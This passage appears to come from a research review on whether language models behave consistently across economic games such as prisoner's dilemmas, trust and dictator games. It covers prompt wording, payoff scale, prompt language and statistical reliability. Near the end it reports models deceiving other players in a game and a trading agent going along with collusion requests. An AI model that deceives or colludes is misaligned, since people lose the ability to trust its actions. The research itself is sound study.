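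This formula omits the game effect because it does not change the order of the models. When the goal is to predict a model's actual cooperation rate, the game effect counts as error. In Table 1, any single game ranks the models perfectly, so the reliability for ranking is 1, but the reliability for predicting rates is 0.90.

All of this assumes that the games are a fair sample from some definable set. Affonso's 38 games include auctions, bargaining and number-guessing contests as well as social dilemmas, so an average across them would not measure cooperativeness, even if it were reliable.

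### Stable level, response and noise

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, express the same idea in an equation drawn from personality psychology:

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

Here Y is behaviour, τ is a stable level, s(X) is the response to situation X, and ε is noise. Only ε makes a model erratic, even when s(X) is large. For a model in a game, τ is the overall average plus the model effect, and s(X) combines the game effect with the interaction between model and game. Harry and Feng separate these two parts of s(X) by adding a term for how a particular person responds to a particular context.

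Harry and Feng study simulated people, which are language models playing characters with written profiles. They propose three checks on whether a simulation resembles a real population: the share of variation that lies between people, the size of the interaction between person and situation, and whether each simulated person's pattern across situations matches the real person's. They include the last two because a simulation could match the first even if all its characters changed their behavior in the same way from one situation to the next.

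They applied the first check to posts by 1,667 Reddit users, each writing in three forums. Differences between people accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the real users' apparent personality traits, compared with 91% when a model played each user from a fixed profile. Some of the other 99% is probably noise, since a single post is weak evidence of anyone's personality. Still, the gap is so wide that a high ICC for a language model isn't a sign that it resembles a person.

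### Few models, and many of them related

Psychologists can recruit hundreds of people, but few studies of language models include as many as 25 models. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.30 between two games has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.62. The result is compatible with no consistency and with more consistency than people usually show. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.30 from zero would take about 44 models. Running the same 25 models more often makes each score more precise but does not increase the sample size.

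Variance estimates are also imprecise when few models are tested. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, each with four harnesses, and had complete results for five of the models. The reliability of an overall safety score was 0.25, but with only five models the 95% interval ran from 0.00 to 0.88, too wide to tell whether the score was almost useless or very reliable. Leaving out one benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58. The model-by-benchmark interaction was the largest component, at about 59% of the variance in that analysis.

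Even these intervals are too narrow if the models are related. Of Affonso's 25 models, 20 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the rest from four other developers. If a shared feature of their training makes Anthropic's four larger models cooperative in two games, they will count as four data points, although they are closer to one. In the worst case, there would be only seven independent data points, one per developer, and the interval around 0.30 would run from about −0.59 to 0.86. The effective number is somewhere between seven and 25, since OpenAI's models differ from one another almost as much as the whole sample does.

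Linguists have the same difficulty, because related languages such as Spanish and Italian are not independent evidence about human language. *Computational Typology* (2025) handles it by splitting each language's effect into a part shared with its family and a part specific to that language. In one example, two grammatical features were correlated across families, but the analysis could not determine whether they were also correlated within families. Similarly, a correlation among models that comes entirely from differences between developers suggests that some developers train more cooperative models, but it would not help anyone choose between two models from the same developer.

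### Partners, limits and scoring rules

A model's score in a game depends partly on the other player. In Affonso's study, 16 models played against one another and against fixed strategies, while the nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies. Differences in cooperation between the two groups may therefore be partly due to their different opponents. Shi and colleagues filled each group with copies of a single model, so whenever the model changed, its partners changed too. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested all 276 pairings of 23 models in four games and found more cooperation when similar models played each other. A model could therefore look more cooperative simply because the test included more models similar to it. The best precaution is to give every model the same set of partners and to treat the partner, like the game,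 as a source of variance.

Some measures depend on the partner's choices by definition. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing, while hunting a hare is safe. Mammadli and colleagues scored cooperativeness in this game as the share of rounds in which both players chose the stag, so a model that always chose it would score zero against a partner that never did.

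Correlations are also less informative when most models score near the bottom or top of a scale. On Affonso's measure of risk-taking, 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09, so any correlation with another game would depend mostly on the other five. Models can also cluster in the middle. In Colonel Blotto, all ten of Mammadli and colleagues' models spread their forces about evenly, and their average scores ranged only from 48.5 to 50.6 out of 100. A low correlation with a game like this is weak evidence of inconsistency, because the models' scores barely differ.

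Researchers often use one word for different things. "Deception" can mean breaking an announcement in one study, making a false statement in another and winning as a werewolf in a third. Mammadli and colleagues scored "risk appetite" in the stag hunt as how often a model chose the stag. In chicken, where two players each dare or swerve and both lose badly if neither swerves, they scored it as how often the model dared. Models that dared more often tended to choose the stag less often. This looks inconsistent if both scores measure risk appetite, but it makes sense if daring is aggressive and choosing the stag is cooperative. The same answers can also give different results under different scoring rules. Gringras calculated that detecting refusals by keyword, instead of having a language model judge the answers, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

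## Does a model play the same game the same way when it is repeated or reworded?

When the same game is run again unchanged, most models seem to make each choice at a fairly steady rate, although it can take hundreds of runs to measure that rate well. Rewording the game can shift the rate by anywhere from one or two percentage points to more than 60, depending on the model.

### Repeating the game

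Mammadli and colleagues used their 300 runs per pairing to work out how many of the differences between their ten models were large enough to detect. The share of detectable differences levelled off at about 150 runs, but some games never separated the models reliably, even with all 300. For question-and-answer tests, by contrast, about five repeats are often enough. These were differences in points earned, and the smallest one they could detect was:

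2.8 × √((ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) / M)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two models' scores from run to run, K is the number of runs against each opponent, M is the number of opponents, and ω² is how much the gap between the two models varies from one opponent to another. Adding runs does not reduce ω², so beyond a certain point it is better to add opponents.

If a model cooperates half the time in n independent runs, the standard error of its cooperation rate, which is the typical size of the chance error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n).

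| Runs of each model | Standard error of a 50% rate | Gap between two models that chance would exceed only 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 62 points |
| 10 | 16 points | 44 points |
| 20 | 11 points | 31 points |
| 300 | 3 points | 8 points |

Studies with 5 to 20 runs can distinguish only models that behave very differently. If one model really cooperates 60% of the time and another 40%, a study with 20 runs of each will show them tied or in the wrong order about 13% of the time.

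Playing ten rounds in each run adds less information than the number of rounds suggests, because models often repeat the same choice. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 made the same choice in all ten rounds about 60% of the time.

With enough runs, a model's cooperation rate changes little when the test is repeated. Han and colleagues ran Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite a second time in four versions of their game, and its cooperation rate changed by 0.2 to 3.8 points. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in six games and repeated part of the test five times with the 13 that their providers still offered. In the prisoner's dilemma, the 13 models' cooperation rates ranged from 8% to 98%, and no model's rate had a standard deviation above 8 points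 across the repeats. A new set of runs could easily reverse the order of models with similar rates, such as GPT-5.2 (59%) and GPT-5 Mini (66%), but not the order of models at opposite ends of the range.

Some researchers try to avoid the need for repeats by setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable next word. Identical prompts can still get different answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations, which can change because a provider's servers process each request alongside a changing mix of others. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny error can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

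Even a perfectly repeatable answer would be a poor measure of how strongly a model tends to cooperate. A model that gives "cooperate" a 55% probability would cooperate every time at temperature zero, and so would one that gives it 99%. If a slight rewording lowered the first model's probability to 45%, that model would appear to switch from full cooperation to none.

### Neutral rewording, labels and order

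*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest test of wording. It tested eight mostly small, older models in the dictator game without giving them a character, running ten neutral versions of the instructions ten times each. Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 hardly departed from an equal split, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and, to some extent, Mixtral were erratic. Gemini was far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin".

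Each model also converted its own free-form answers into numbers, so some of the variation may come from that step. The results are little help in ranking the models, because so many of them favoured an equal split.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) varied how the moves in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma were worded while keeping the payoffs the same. Four models each played against a copy of themselves, with 30 runs per version. One version called the moves "cooperate" and "defect", another described them as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, and a third described cooperation as safer but vulnerable and defection as riskier but potentially more rewarding. The largest difference in cooperation between any two versions was 19.3 points for GPT-5.2, 9.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (the only one that could easily be due to chance), 8.8 for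 DeepSeek V3.2 and 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The layout of the game's history mattered less. Switching between a table and sentences, or adding summary statistics, moved cooperation by at most 13.8 percentage points, and only GPT-5.2's shift of 6.2 points was clearly more than noise. Every player had a character with instructions to be strategic and look for patterns to exploit, so these figures may not hold for a model without one. Presenting those instructions as a list instead of prose cut GPT-5.2's cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%.

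Some of that fall came from the two copies reacting to each other. Against fixed strategies, the same change moved GPT-5.2 by only 27 points on average. DeepSeek shifted less against a copy of itself than against fixed strategies. Testing a model against itself can therefore overstate or understate how sensitive it is to wording. The largest shifts alone also don't show whether the models' ranking changed.

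The order of the options can matter too, and Cobben and colleagues list it among the biases behind their models' failures to choose what was best for everyone. In the prompts that Han and colleagues used, Option A was always defection, so a model with a slight preference for the first option would have looked less cooperative than it was. Making cooperation Option A in half of the runs would cancel out such a preference.

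### Cover stories

Cobben and colleagues wrote 490 of their scenarios as prisoner's dilemmas with realistic stories. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same decision. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 49% of these stories but only 1.5% of the time in Affonso's abstract version. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated less in the stories (18%) than in the abstract game (56.8%), so the two models' ranking reversed between the studies.

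Besides the stories, the two studies differed in the number of rounds. Affonso's models usually played ten, while Cobben and colleagues asked for a single decision. A model that cooperates to encourage future cooperation has no reason to do so in a single round, which could explain Gemini's lower rate in the stories. Losing that incentive can't explain GPT-5 Nano's higher rate, so the stories probably made some difference. To know for sure, the same models would have to play the same number of rounds with and without a story.

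Smaller changes in a description can also affect how models behave. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told players how similar their partner was to them, and found less cooperation when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) studied collusion by a trading agent, changing how the prompt described its counterparty but not the trading instructions. A description framed around losses made the agent 15 percentage points more likely to go along with a request, based on 240 requests in 40 runs. The effect weakened over the six requests in each run, though the later requests may have been harder to go along with.

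### The size of the stakes

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game unchanged. The best reply to each move stays the same, so standard theory predicts that behaviour will too. Han and colleagues tested this with five models, each playing copies of itself in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise: 2 each if both players cooperate, 6 each if both defect, and 10 for a lone cooperator while the defector gets 0. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran 200 games with each model at each scale. These are some of the cooperation rates, in per cent:

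| Model | Penalties × 0.01 | Penalties × 1 | Penalties × 1,000 | Largest difference among all ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 77.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 9.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 57.6 | 65.3 | 24.3 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 45.2 | 40.1 | 8.1 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 80.9 | 86.5 | 63.6 points |

Grok was the least cooperative model at the smallest scale and the most cooperative at the original one. The correlation between the models' cooperation rankings at those two scales is −0.3.

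The five models ranked in the same order at multipliers of 1, 2, 5 and 10, although their rates moved by up to about ten points. Grok's rate then fell to 65.4% at a multiplier of 100 and recovered to 86.5% at 1,000. That dip is hard to explain as a response to the size of the stakes.

The effect was already present in the first round, before the players had any history to react to. Grok's first-round cooperation rate varied by 76 points across the scales. The number of printed digits doesn't seem to explain the effect, at least for Gemini, whose cooperation changed by about a point when the researchers added a decimal place without changing the amounts. Every player was also told it was cooperative or selfish, so the rates average over two assigned characters and may not describe a model without one.

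Models may not always be sensitive to the scale of payoffs. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* also multiplied the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Its formal model predicted that players would start to cooperate at 50% similarity whatever the multiplier. If only the reward for mutual cooperation rose, it predicted that they would start at 20% or 10%. The language models' behaviour fitted these predictions quite well.

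Einwiller and colleagues found that as the amount to divide in the dictator game increased, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away a larger share, whereas people tend to give a smaller one.

### The language of the prompt

Han and colleagues ran all their games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. With the original penalties, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 86% of the time in English and 50% in Vietnamese. Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated less in Vietnamese than in English (26% versus 44%), while Grok cooperated more (99% versus 88%). For Gemini and Qwen, each model's rate differed by less than ten percentage points across English, French and Vietnamese.

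The models ranked in nearly the same order in those three languages. Grok was always first, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Nano took second and third place, and Claude and Qwen were at the bottom. In Chinese, Claude cooperated 69% of the time and came second, almost level with Gemini. But the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties and then told the models to maximise their reward, so Claude's higher rank in Chinese may come from a confusing instruction rather than the language.

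Across languages and scales, differences between models accounted for 45% of the variation in cooperation rates. Effects of language and scale that all the models shared accounted for only 11%. Another 35% came from models reacting differently to the language or scale, which can change how they rank by cooperation rate.

The effect of language can also depend on the game. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, with and without messages between the players. They used the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages reduced Llama's penalties in Arabic and in most of the English tests but increased them in Vietnamese. In the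 battle of the sexes, messages never hurt Llama in Vietnamese, but Llama often did slightly better without them in English and Arabic.

Adding messages changes the game itself, so the relevant finding is that their effect differed between languages. This finding is tentative because Buscemi and colleagues ran each configuration only ten times, gave every player a personality, and found wide margins of error in the second game. The study also tested only two models, so it provides very little evidence about whether language changes how models rank.

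### When a new wording makes a new situation

Many of these tests arguably don't hold the situation constant. Recasting an abstract table of payoffs as a deal between business partners gives the players obligations and a reputation to protect. People respond to such cues too. In an experiment by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the Community Game than when it was called the Wall Street Game. A model that cooperates with a business partner and defects in an abstract game may therefore have a conditional profile rather than an unstable disposition.

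This is a good reply for cover stories, and for labels such as "exploit", which tell the player how others might judge a move. It also covers some changes of unit. Einwiller and colleagues asked models to divide litres of water and kilograms of rice as well as money, and they acknowledge that such changes do not leave the task exactly the same. The reply may apply in part to the rescaled penalties, since in a criminal interrogation a penalty of 0.02 seems trivial and one of 2,000 does not. But it can't explain why "BTC" should make a model more generous than "Bitcoin" does, or why a bulleted list should make a model defect.

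Even where the reply applies, a conditional profile has to recur in new stories of the same kind. Researchers could test this with the 490 stories of Cobben and colleagues by grouping them by theme, finding each model's pattern in half of the stories and checking it in the rest.

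## Does a model that cooperates in one game cooperate and trust in others?

Models at the extremes seem fairly consistent. In the largest study of the question, the model that cooperated least also trusted least, and the model that trusted most was among the most cooperative. There is much less evidence of consistency for the models in between, and a model's cooperation rate can change greatly even between versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

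### Cooperation and trust in 25 models

Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games without a system prompt. The data cover 51,906 plays and 826,990 decisions.

| Category | Games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 10 | Four prisoner's dilemmas, three public-good games, a commons dilemma |
| Coordination | 6 | Stag hunt, battle of the sexes |
| Strategic depth | 5 | Guessing two-thirds of the average guess |
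| Competition | 4 | Auctions, Colonel Blotto |
| Risk | 4 | Chicken |
| Trust | 3 | Single and repeated trust games, an employer's wage and a worker's effort |
| Fairness | 3 | Ultimatum game, dictator game |
| Negotiation | 3 | Dividing 100 tokens |

The cooperation rate, averaged over the ten cooperation games, ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The three other large Claude models were within three percentage points of Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

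GPT-5 Nano's average cooperation rate was so low that it could have cooperated only rarely in any of the ten games, so its level was consistent across them. The large Claude models' rates varied widely. Prisoner's dilemmas probably make up most of the 56 to 90 plays behind each frontier model's average, because the design gave the prisoner's dilemma 13 fixed opponents and most other games about three.

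Affonso scored trust from 0 to 1, and models ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5, which cooperated 70.4% of the time. But Llama 3.3 70B, the only Meta model tested, cooperated 19.9% of the time and scored 0.59, slightly above the average for Anthropic's models. Across the seven developers, average cooperation and average trust correlate at about 0.1. Without Meta, the correlation is about 0.8. Seven developers are too few to tell which figure is closer to the truth, since the 95% confidence interval around 0.1 runs from about −0.7 to 0.8.

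The paper asks whether a model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma also trusts in the trust game, but it reports no correlations between games. Its closest evidence is a principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for much of the variation in many scores. The first dimension accounted for 24.8% of the variation and the second for 10.1%. However, the scores measured things like how varied a model's choices were and how much they changed at the end of a game, so the first dimension could be a general habit of sticking to one move rather than cooperativeness.

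*Social Priors* (2026) tested trust in models that researchers had trained to be prosocial or antisocial. When the models had no record of the other player's behaviour, the prosocial ones sent more money and expected more back than the antisocial ones, but the antisocial models still sent more than the original model had before this training. After ten exchanges in which the partner had reciprocated, the prosocial models sent about $8.6 whether or not the partner was using an AI assistant. The antisocial models sent $7.3 to a partner without an assistant and $3.7 to one with an assistant. The prosocial models were therefore more trusting, as expected, but the antisocial models were still quite trusting towards a partner who had reciprocated without using an assistant.

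### Games in which models barely differ

Models differed much less in other categories than in cooperation. Their coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and their competitiveness scores from 0.28 to 0.38. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was about 0.5 for cooperation, compared with 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth.

Affonso suggests that models learn to reason about games in pre-training, from documents that overlap between developers, while each developer's post-training determines how cooperative its models are. This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because it did not vary training. The similar scores are also weak evidence that models have similar dispositions, because many of these games are strong situations. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, for example, the best strategy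 is to bid what the item is worth to you, so a generous bidder and a selfish one would have little reason to bid differently.

Cooperative models did not demand less in negotiation either. In one of the negotiation games, two players each claim a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than 100. Models' average demands fell between 32% and 51% of the total, apparently regardless of how cooperative they were. This is evidence against a single trait of niceness, which should make a model both cooperate more and ask for less.

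This is not very strong evidence against a trait of niceness, though. Demanding much more than half is risky, so selfish players also have a reason to be moderate. The demands come from games between models. Only the 16 cheaper models played those games, so the data exclude every model that cooperated more than 57% of the time. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% in this game, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more, and offered less in the ultimatum game. This is roughly what we would expect if models had a trait of niceness.

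### Responses to a partner's last move

Models with similar cooperation rates can treat their partners differently. These are some of the rates, in per cent, at which models cooperated overall and in the round after their partner had cooperated or defected:

| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 |
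| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Most models reciprocated. GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same overall cooperation rate, but GPT-4o Mini was almost four times as likely to forgive a defection. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation, which matches no standard strategy. Its choices may have had little to do with the payoffs. If so, its unusual mix of low cooperation and high trust is weak evidence of how willing it is to cooperate or trust.

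Affonso sorts the models into types, including "strict reciprocators" such as Claude Opus 4.6 and "grudge-holders" such as Gemini 3 Flash, which forgive less than 3% of defections. The boundaries between the types are rather arbitrary. GPT-4.1 forgave 1.5% of defections, which meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but Affonso classifies it as a strict reciprocator.

The frontier models faced only fixed strategies, while the cheaper ones also played one another, and the conditional rates give a rough idea of how much this matters. In the rounds used to calculate these rates, Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated 72% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's had cooperated 50%. If both models had partners who cooperated half the time, the rates imply that Opus would cooperate about 49% of the time and Haiku about 37%, a gap of 12 points instead of 32. Haiku partly caused its partners' defections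 by defecting itself, but the difference in opponents probably explains a good deal of the gap between Anthropic's large and small models.

The frontier models also played each opponent only once per game, and a single play can be misleading. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes records of two 12-round prisoner's dilemmas that Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 played under the same rules. In one, both models cooperated in every round, but in the other they cooperated in only three of their 24 combined moves.

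### The same dilemma in other studies

GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are "unconditional defectors" in Affonso's classification. The study hardly varied how the games were framed, so other studies are the best check on whether the label applies under other framings. All three models have cooperated often in other prisoner's dilemmas.

In Cobben and colleagues' realistic stories, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 49% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 66%. In Yue and colleagues' tournament, GPT-5 Mini averaged 1.836 points per round. Two players who both cooperated got 2 points each, and two who both defected got nothing. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the partner lost 1. GPT-5 Mini almost certainly cooperated most of the time in the tournament also, because a model that nearly always defected could average 1.836 only if its partners kept cooperating anyway.

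De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and other models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*. They told each model about its partner's reputation and showed it a picture of the partner's facial expression after each of 20 rounds. The partner followed either a generous or an exploitative script. Claude 3.5 cooperated most, at 56.8%, and GPT-4o least, at 42.9%. Gemini's rate was between the two, which is at least five times its rate in Affonso's games.

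Knowing when the game will end may explain part of the difference for GPT-5 Mini. Standard theory predicts that selfish, fully rational players will defect throughout if they know which round is last. The theory allows cooperation if any round could be followed by another, as in the game Yue and colleagues used. But knowing the last round can't explain the 66% in the stories, which called for only one decision. Whatever the explanation, these models' defection depended on something in the prompt or the rules.

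The models that de Melo and colleagues tested also differed in which cues influenced them most. Claude 3.5 responded mainly to how the partner played. GPT-4o gave almost as much weight to the partner's reputation as to the partner's play, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most sensitive to facial expressions. Each model had 702 runs, so these differences are unlikely to be noise. The differences look like conditional profiles, but they come from a single game.

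### The last round

In the final round of Affonso's cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did. This gap appeared suddenly, since the two were almost level in round nine, at 55.6% and 54.1%. Nobody could have predicted it from their overall cooperation rates of 71.5% and 56.2%. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds.

Claude's 57% probably averages over different responses to partners who had cooperated and partners who had defected. Given how it usually responds to each, we would expect this rate if about six in ten of its partners had cooperated in round nine. Claude seems to have kept reciprocating as if another round would follow.

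Claude might cooperate in the last round for its own sake, as a "terminal value" in Affonso's words, or because it doesn't take the game's end into account. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found the second kind of behaviour in Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes playing a public-good game. People's contributions usually decline from round to round, but the models' stayed flat or rose. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, yet they did not defect in the last round even when the prompt pointed it out. Teo concludes that they were recalling a response to a general type of game rather than working out what to do in each round.

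Claude Opus 4.6 is much more capable than these models, and defecting in the last round requires only noticing that nobody can retaliate. Claude could probably work this out, since Affonso's prompts numbered the rounds. It may still have been reciprocating out of habit. A single-round game with a stranger would better test whether it values cooperation for its own sake, because it would have no earlier move to reciprocate and no later one to influence.

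Other models also changed abruptly in the last round. GPT-4.1 fell from 47.1% in round nine to 1.5% in round ten, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 60.9% to 32.2%. De Melo and colleagues found a similar range of last-round behavior in their 20-round games with Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, from continued cooperation to systematic defection. The three older models behaved much the same in the last round as they had before.

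### Tournaments with an uncertain end

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which language models played each other and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Players didn't know which round would be the last, but they knew the fixed probability that a match would end after each round. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored above average in one phase tended to have more copies in the next.

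The chance of another round determines whether cooperation can pay. The payoffs were the same as in the prisoner's dilemma table at the start. Let c be the chance of another round, and suppose that the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Always cooperating earns 3 / (1 − c) points on average, while always defecting earns 5 + c / (1 − c). Cooperation does at least as well if:

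3 / (1 − c) ≥ 5 + c / (1 − c), which simplifies to c ≥ 0.5

Cooperation can therefore pay if the match has a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round, but not if it has a 75% chance. The two main models responded to this very differently:

| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate | Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 87.1% | 76.8% |
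| 75% | 95.7% | 2.2% |

OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in all seven of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, including two with older models, but the gap ranged from 2 to 93 points. The ranking also held in Affonso's games, where GPT-4o Mini cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash (50.3% versus 28.5%). However, this ranking covers only two companies' models, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once.

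They describe each model's style with a "strategic fingerprint", its probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the final tournament, which added Claude 3 Haiku, the models differed most in how they reacted to being exploited. Claude cooperated in the next round 62.6% of the time, GPT-4o Mini 47.3% and Gemini 9.1%. In an earlier tournament with the same 10% chance of ending but mostly classic strategies as opponents, GPT-4o Mini had cooperated after being exploited only 15.5% of the time and Gemini 3.4%. GPT-4o Mini was the more forgiving of the two both times, but its fingerprint changed a great deal with its opponents.

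The models' written explanations suggest that Gemini's switch to defection was deliberate. In a sample of these explanations, Payne and Alloui-Cros found only one case in which Gemini mentioned the 75% chance of the match ending and still cooperated. In that case, it had miscalculated the average match length as four rounds instead of 1.33.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Reasoning models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. If this made them less cooperative in many games, it could produce consistency across games, because the same models would cooperate less in each of them.

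Some evidence suggests that it does. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning reduced cooperation in several economic games and also made models less willing to punish players who broke norms. Groups that included reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 became less cooperative over repeated rounds and earned less than groups without them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested models in public-good games where players could join an institution that sanctioned others. Traditional models hardly ever free-rode on other players' contributions, while reasoning models free-rode much more often and earned less overall.

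Affonso's results don't fit this pattern. Turning on extended reasoning barely changed how often Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated (39.8% without it, 39.3% with it) or how often Gemini 2.5 Flash did (28.5% without it, 26.5% with it). DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than its ordinary model, V3 (36.6% versus 31.0%). One possible reason is that even the models without extended reasoning wrote out some reasoning before each choice, so the two conditions differed less than they seem to. Another is that *Corrupted by Reasoning* compared different models, whose training may have differed in other ways. Affonso's Claude and Gemini comparisons avoid that problem because they turn reasoning on and off in the same model.

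Newer reasoning models seem to respond more closely to the payoffs. de Melo and colleagues had models play a harmony game, which looks like a prisoner's dilemma except that each player does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. The reasoning models cooperated almost every time, while the older models did so less reliably. So when a newer model defects in a prisoner's dilemma, it is probably not just misunderstanding the game. But de Melo and colleagues point out that the two generations also differ in size, training data and safety training, so the improvement may not come from reasoning.

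### New releases under old names

Affonso reports that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which is both newer and in a smaller size class. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 38.5% and then to 6.3%. Between the two Nano models, it fell from 15.1% to 1.5%. Cooperation rose with each version of Google's Flash models, from 2.0 to 2.5 (28.5%) to 3.

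Cooperation rates also shifted among larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, well above GPT-5 Mini and Nano, but it is a bigger model and faced only fixed strategies. It is better compared with GPT-5.3, which was tested the same way and cooperated 23.0% of the time. Google's models have not become steadily more cooperative either, since Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7%.

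The average cooperation rates of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models changed by less than two points between versions 4.5 and 4.6. But Sonnet's cooperation in the final round rose from 32.2% to 58.9%, so its conditional behaviour changed.

These changes make it unclear what a statement about "Gemini" or "GPT" refers to, because the product name stays the same while the model's disposition changes. Payne and Alloui-Cros described Google's models as ruthless and OpenAI's as highly cooperative, which was accurate for the releases they tested. In Affonso's study of later releases, the order was reversed, with Gemini 3 Flash cooperating 56.8% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%.

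The developer's name does not predict cooperation much better, although Affonso calls it the dominant predictor. In the published cooperation rates, differences between developers account for about 40% of the variation among the 25 models, but sorting the models at random into groups of the same sizes would account for about 25% on average. With so few models, the gap could be due to chance. Anthropic's four large models cooperate at very similar rates, but the rates for OpenAI's eight models range from 1.5% to 53.7%.

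### Comparison with people

People's decisions in different economic games correlate at about 0.2 on average, and there is no equivalent figure for these models. Affonso's data are public, so other researchers could calculate the correlation for every pair of cooperation, trust and fairness games. Repeating the calculation after subtracting each developer's average would show whether consistency remains among models from the same company.

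The correlations among the ten cooperation games may well be higher for models than for people, because the models' overall cooperation rates differ enormously. GPT-5 Nano, for example, must have been near the bottom in nearly all ten. The correlation between cooperation and trust is much harder to guess, since the developers' averages are compatible with almost any value.

Even a high correlation might partly reflect the prompts. Affonso presented every game in the same format, with the rules first, then the history, then a question. A model that treats this format as an abstract exercise in game theory may defect in every game, though it might cooperate in all of them if they were written as stories. A stricter test would correlate models' cooperation in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma with their trust in a differently written trust game from another study.

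## Does a model that deceives in one setting deceive in others?

A model's rate of deception in one setting is a poor guide to its rate in another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deceived the other players in 90% of its runs of a game about a deadly room. Yet in a separate test of nine models on ordinary work tasks, it deceived least often in all three kinds of task. Models differ a great deal under identical conditions, so the choice of model matters, but which model looks most honest depends on the test.

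The question is hard to answer partly because researchers use "deception" for lies that a role requires, broken promises and silence about a danger.

### Lying because the role requires it

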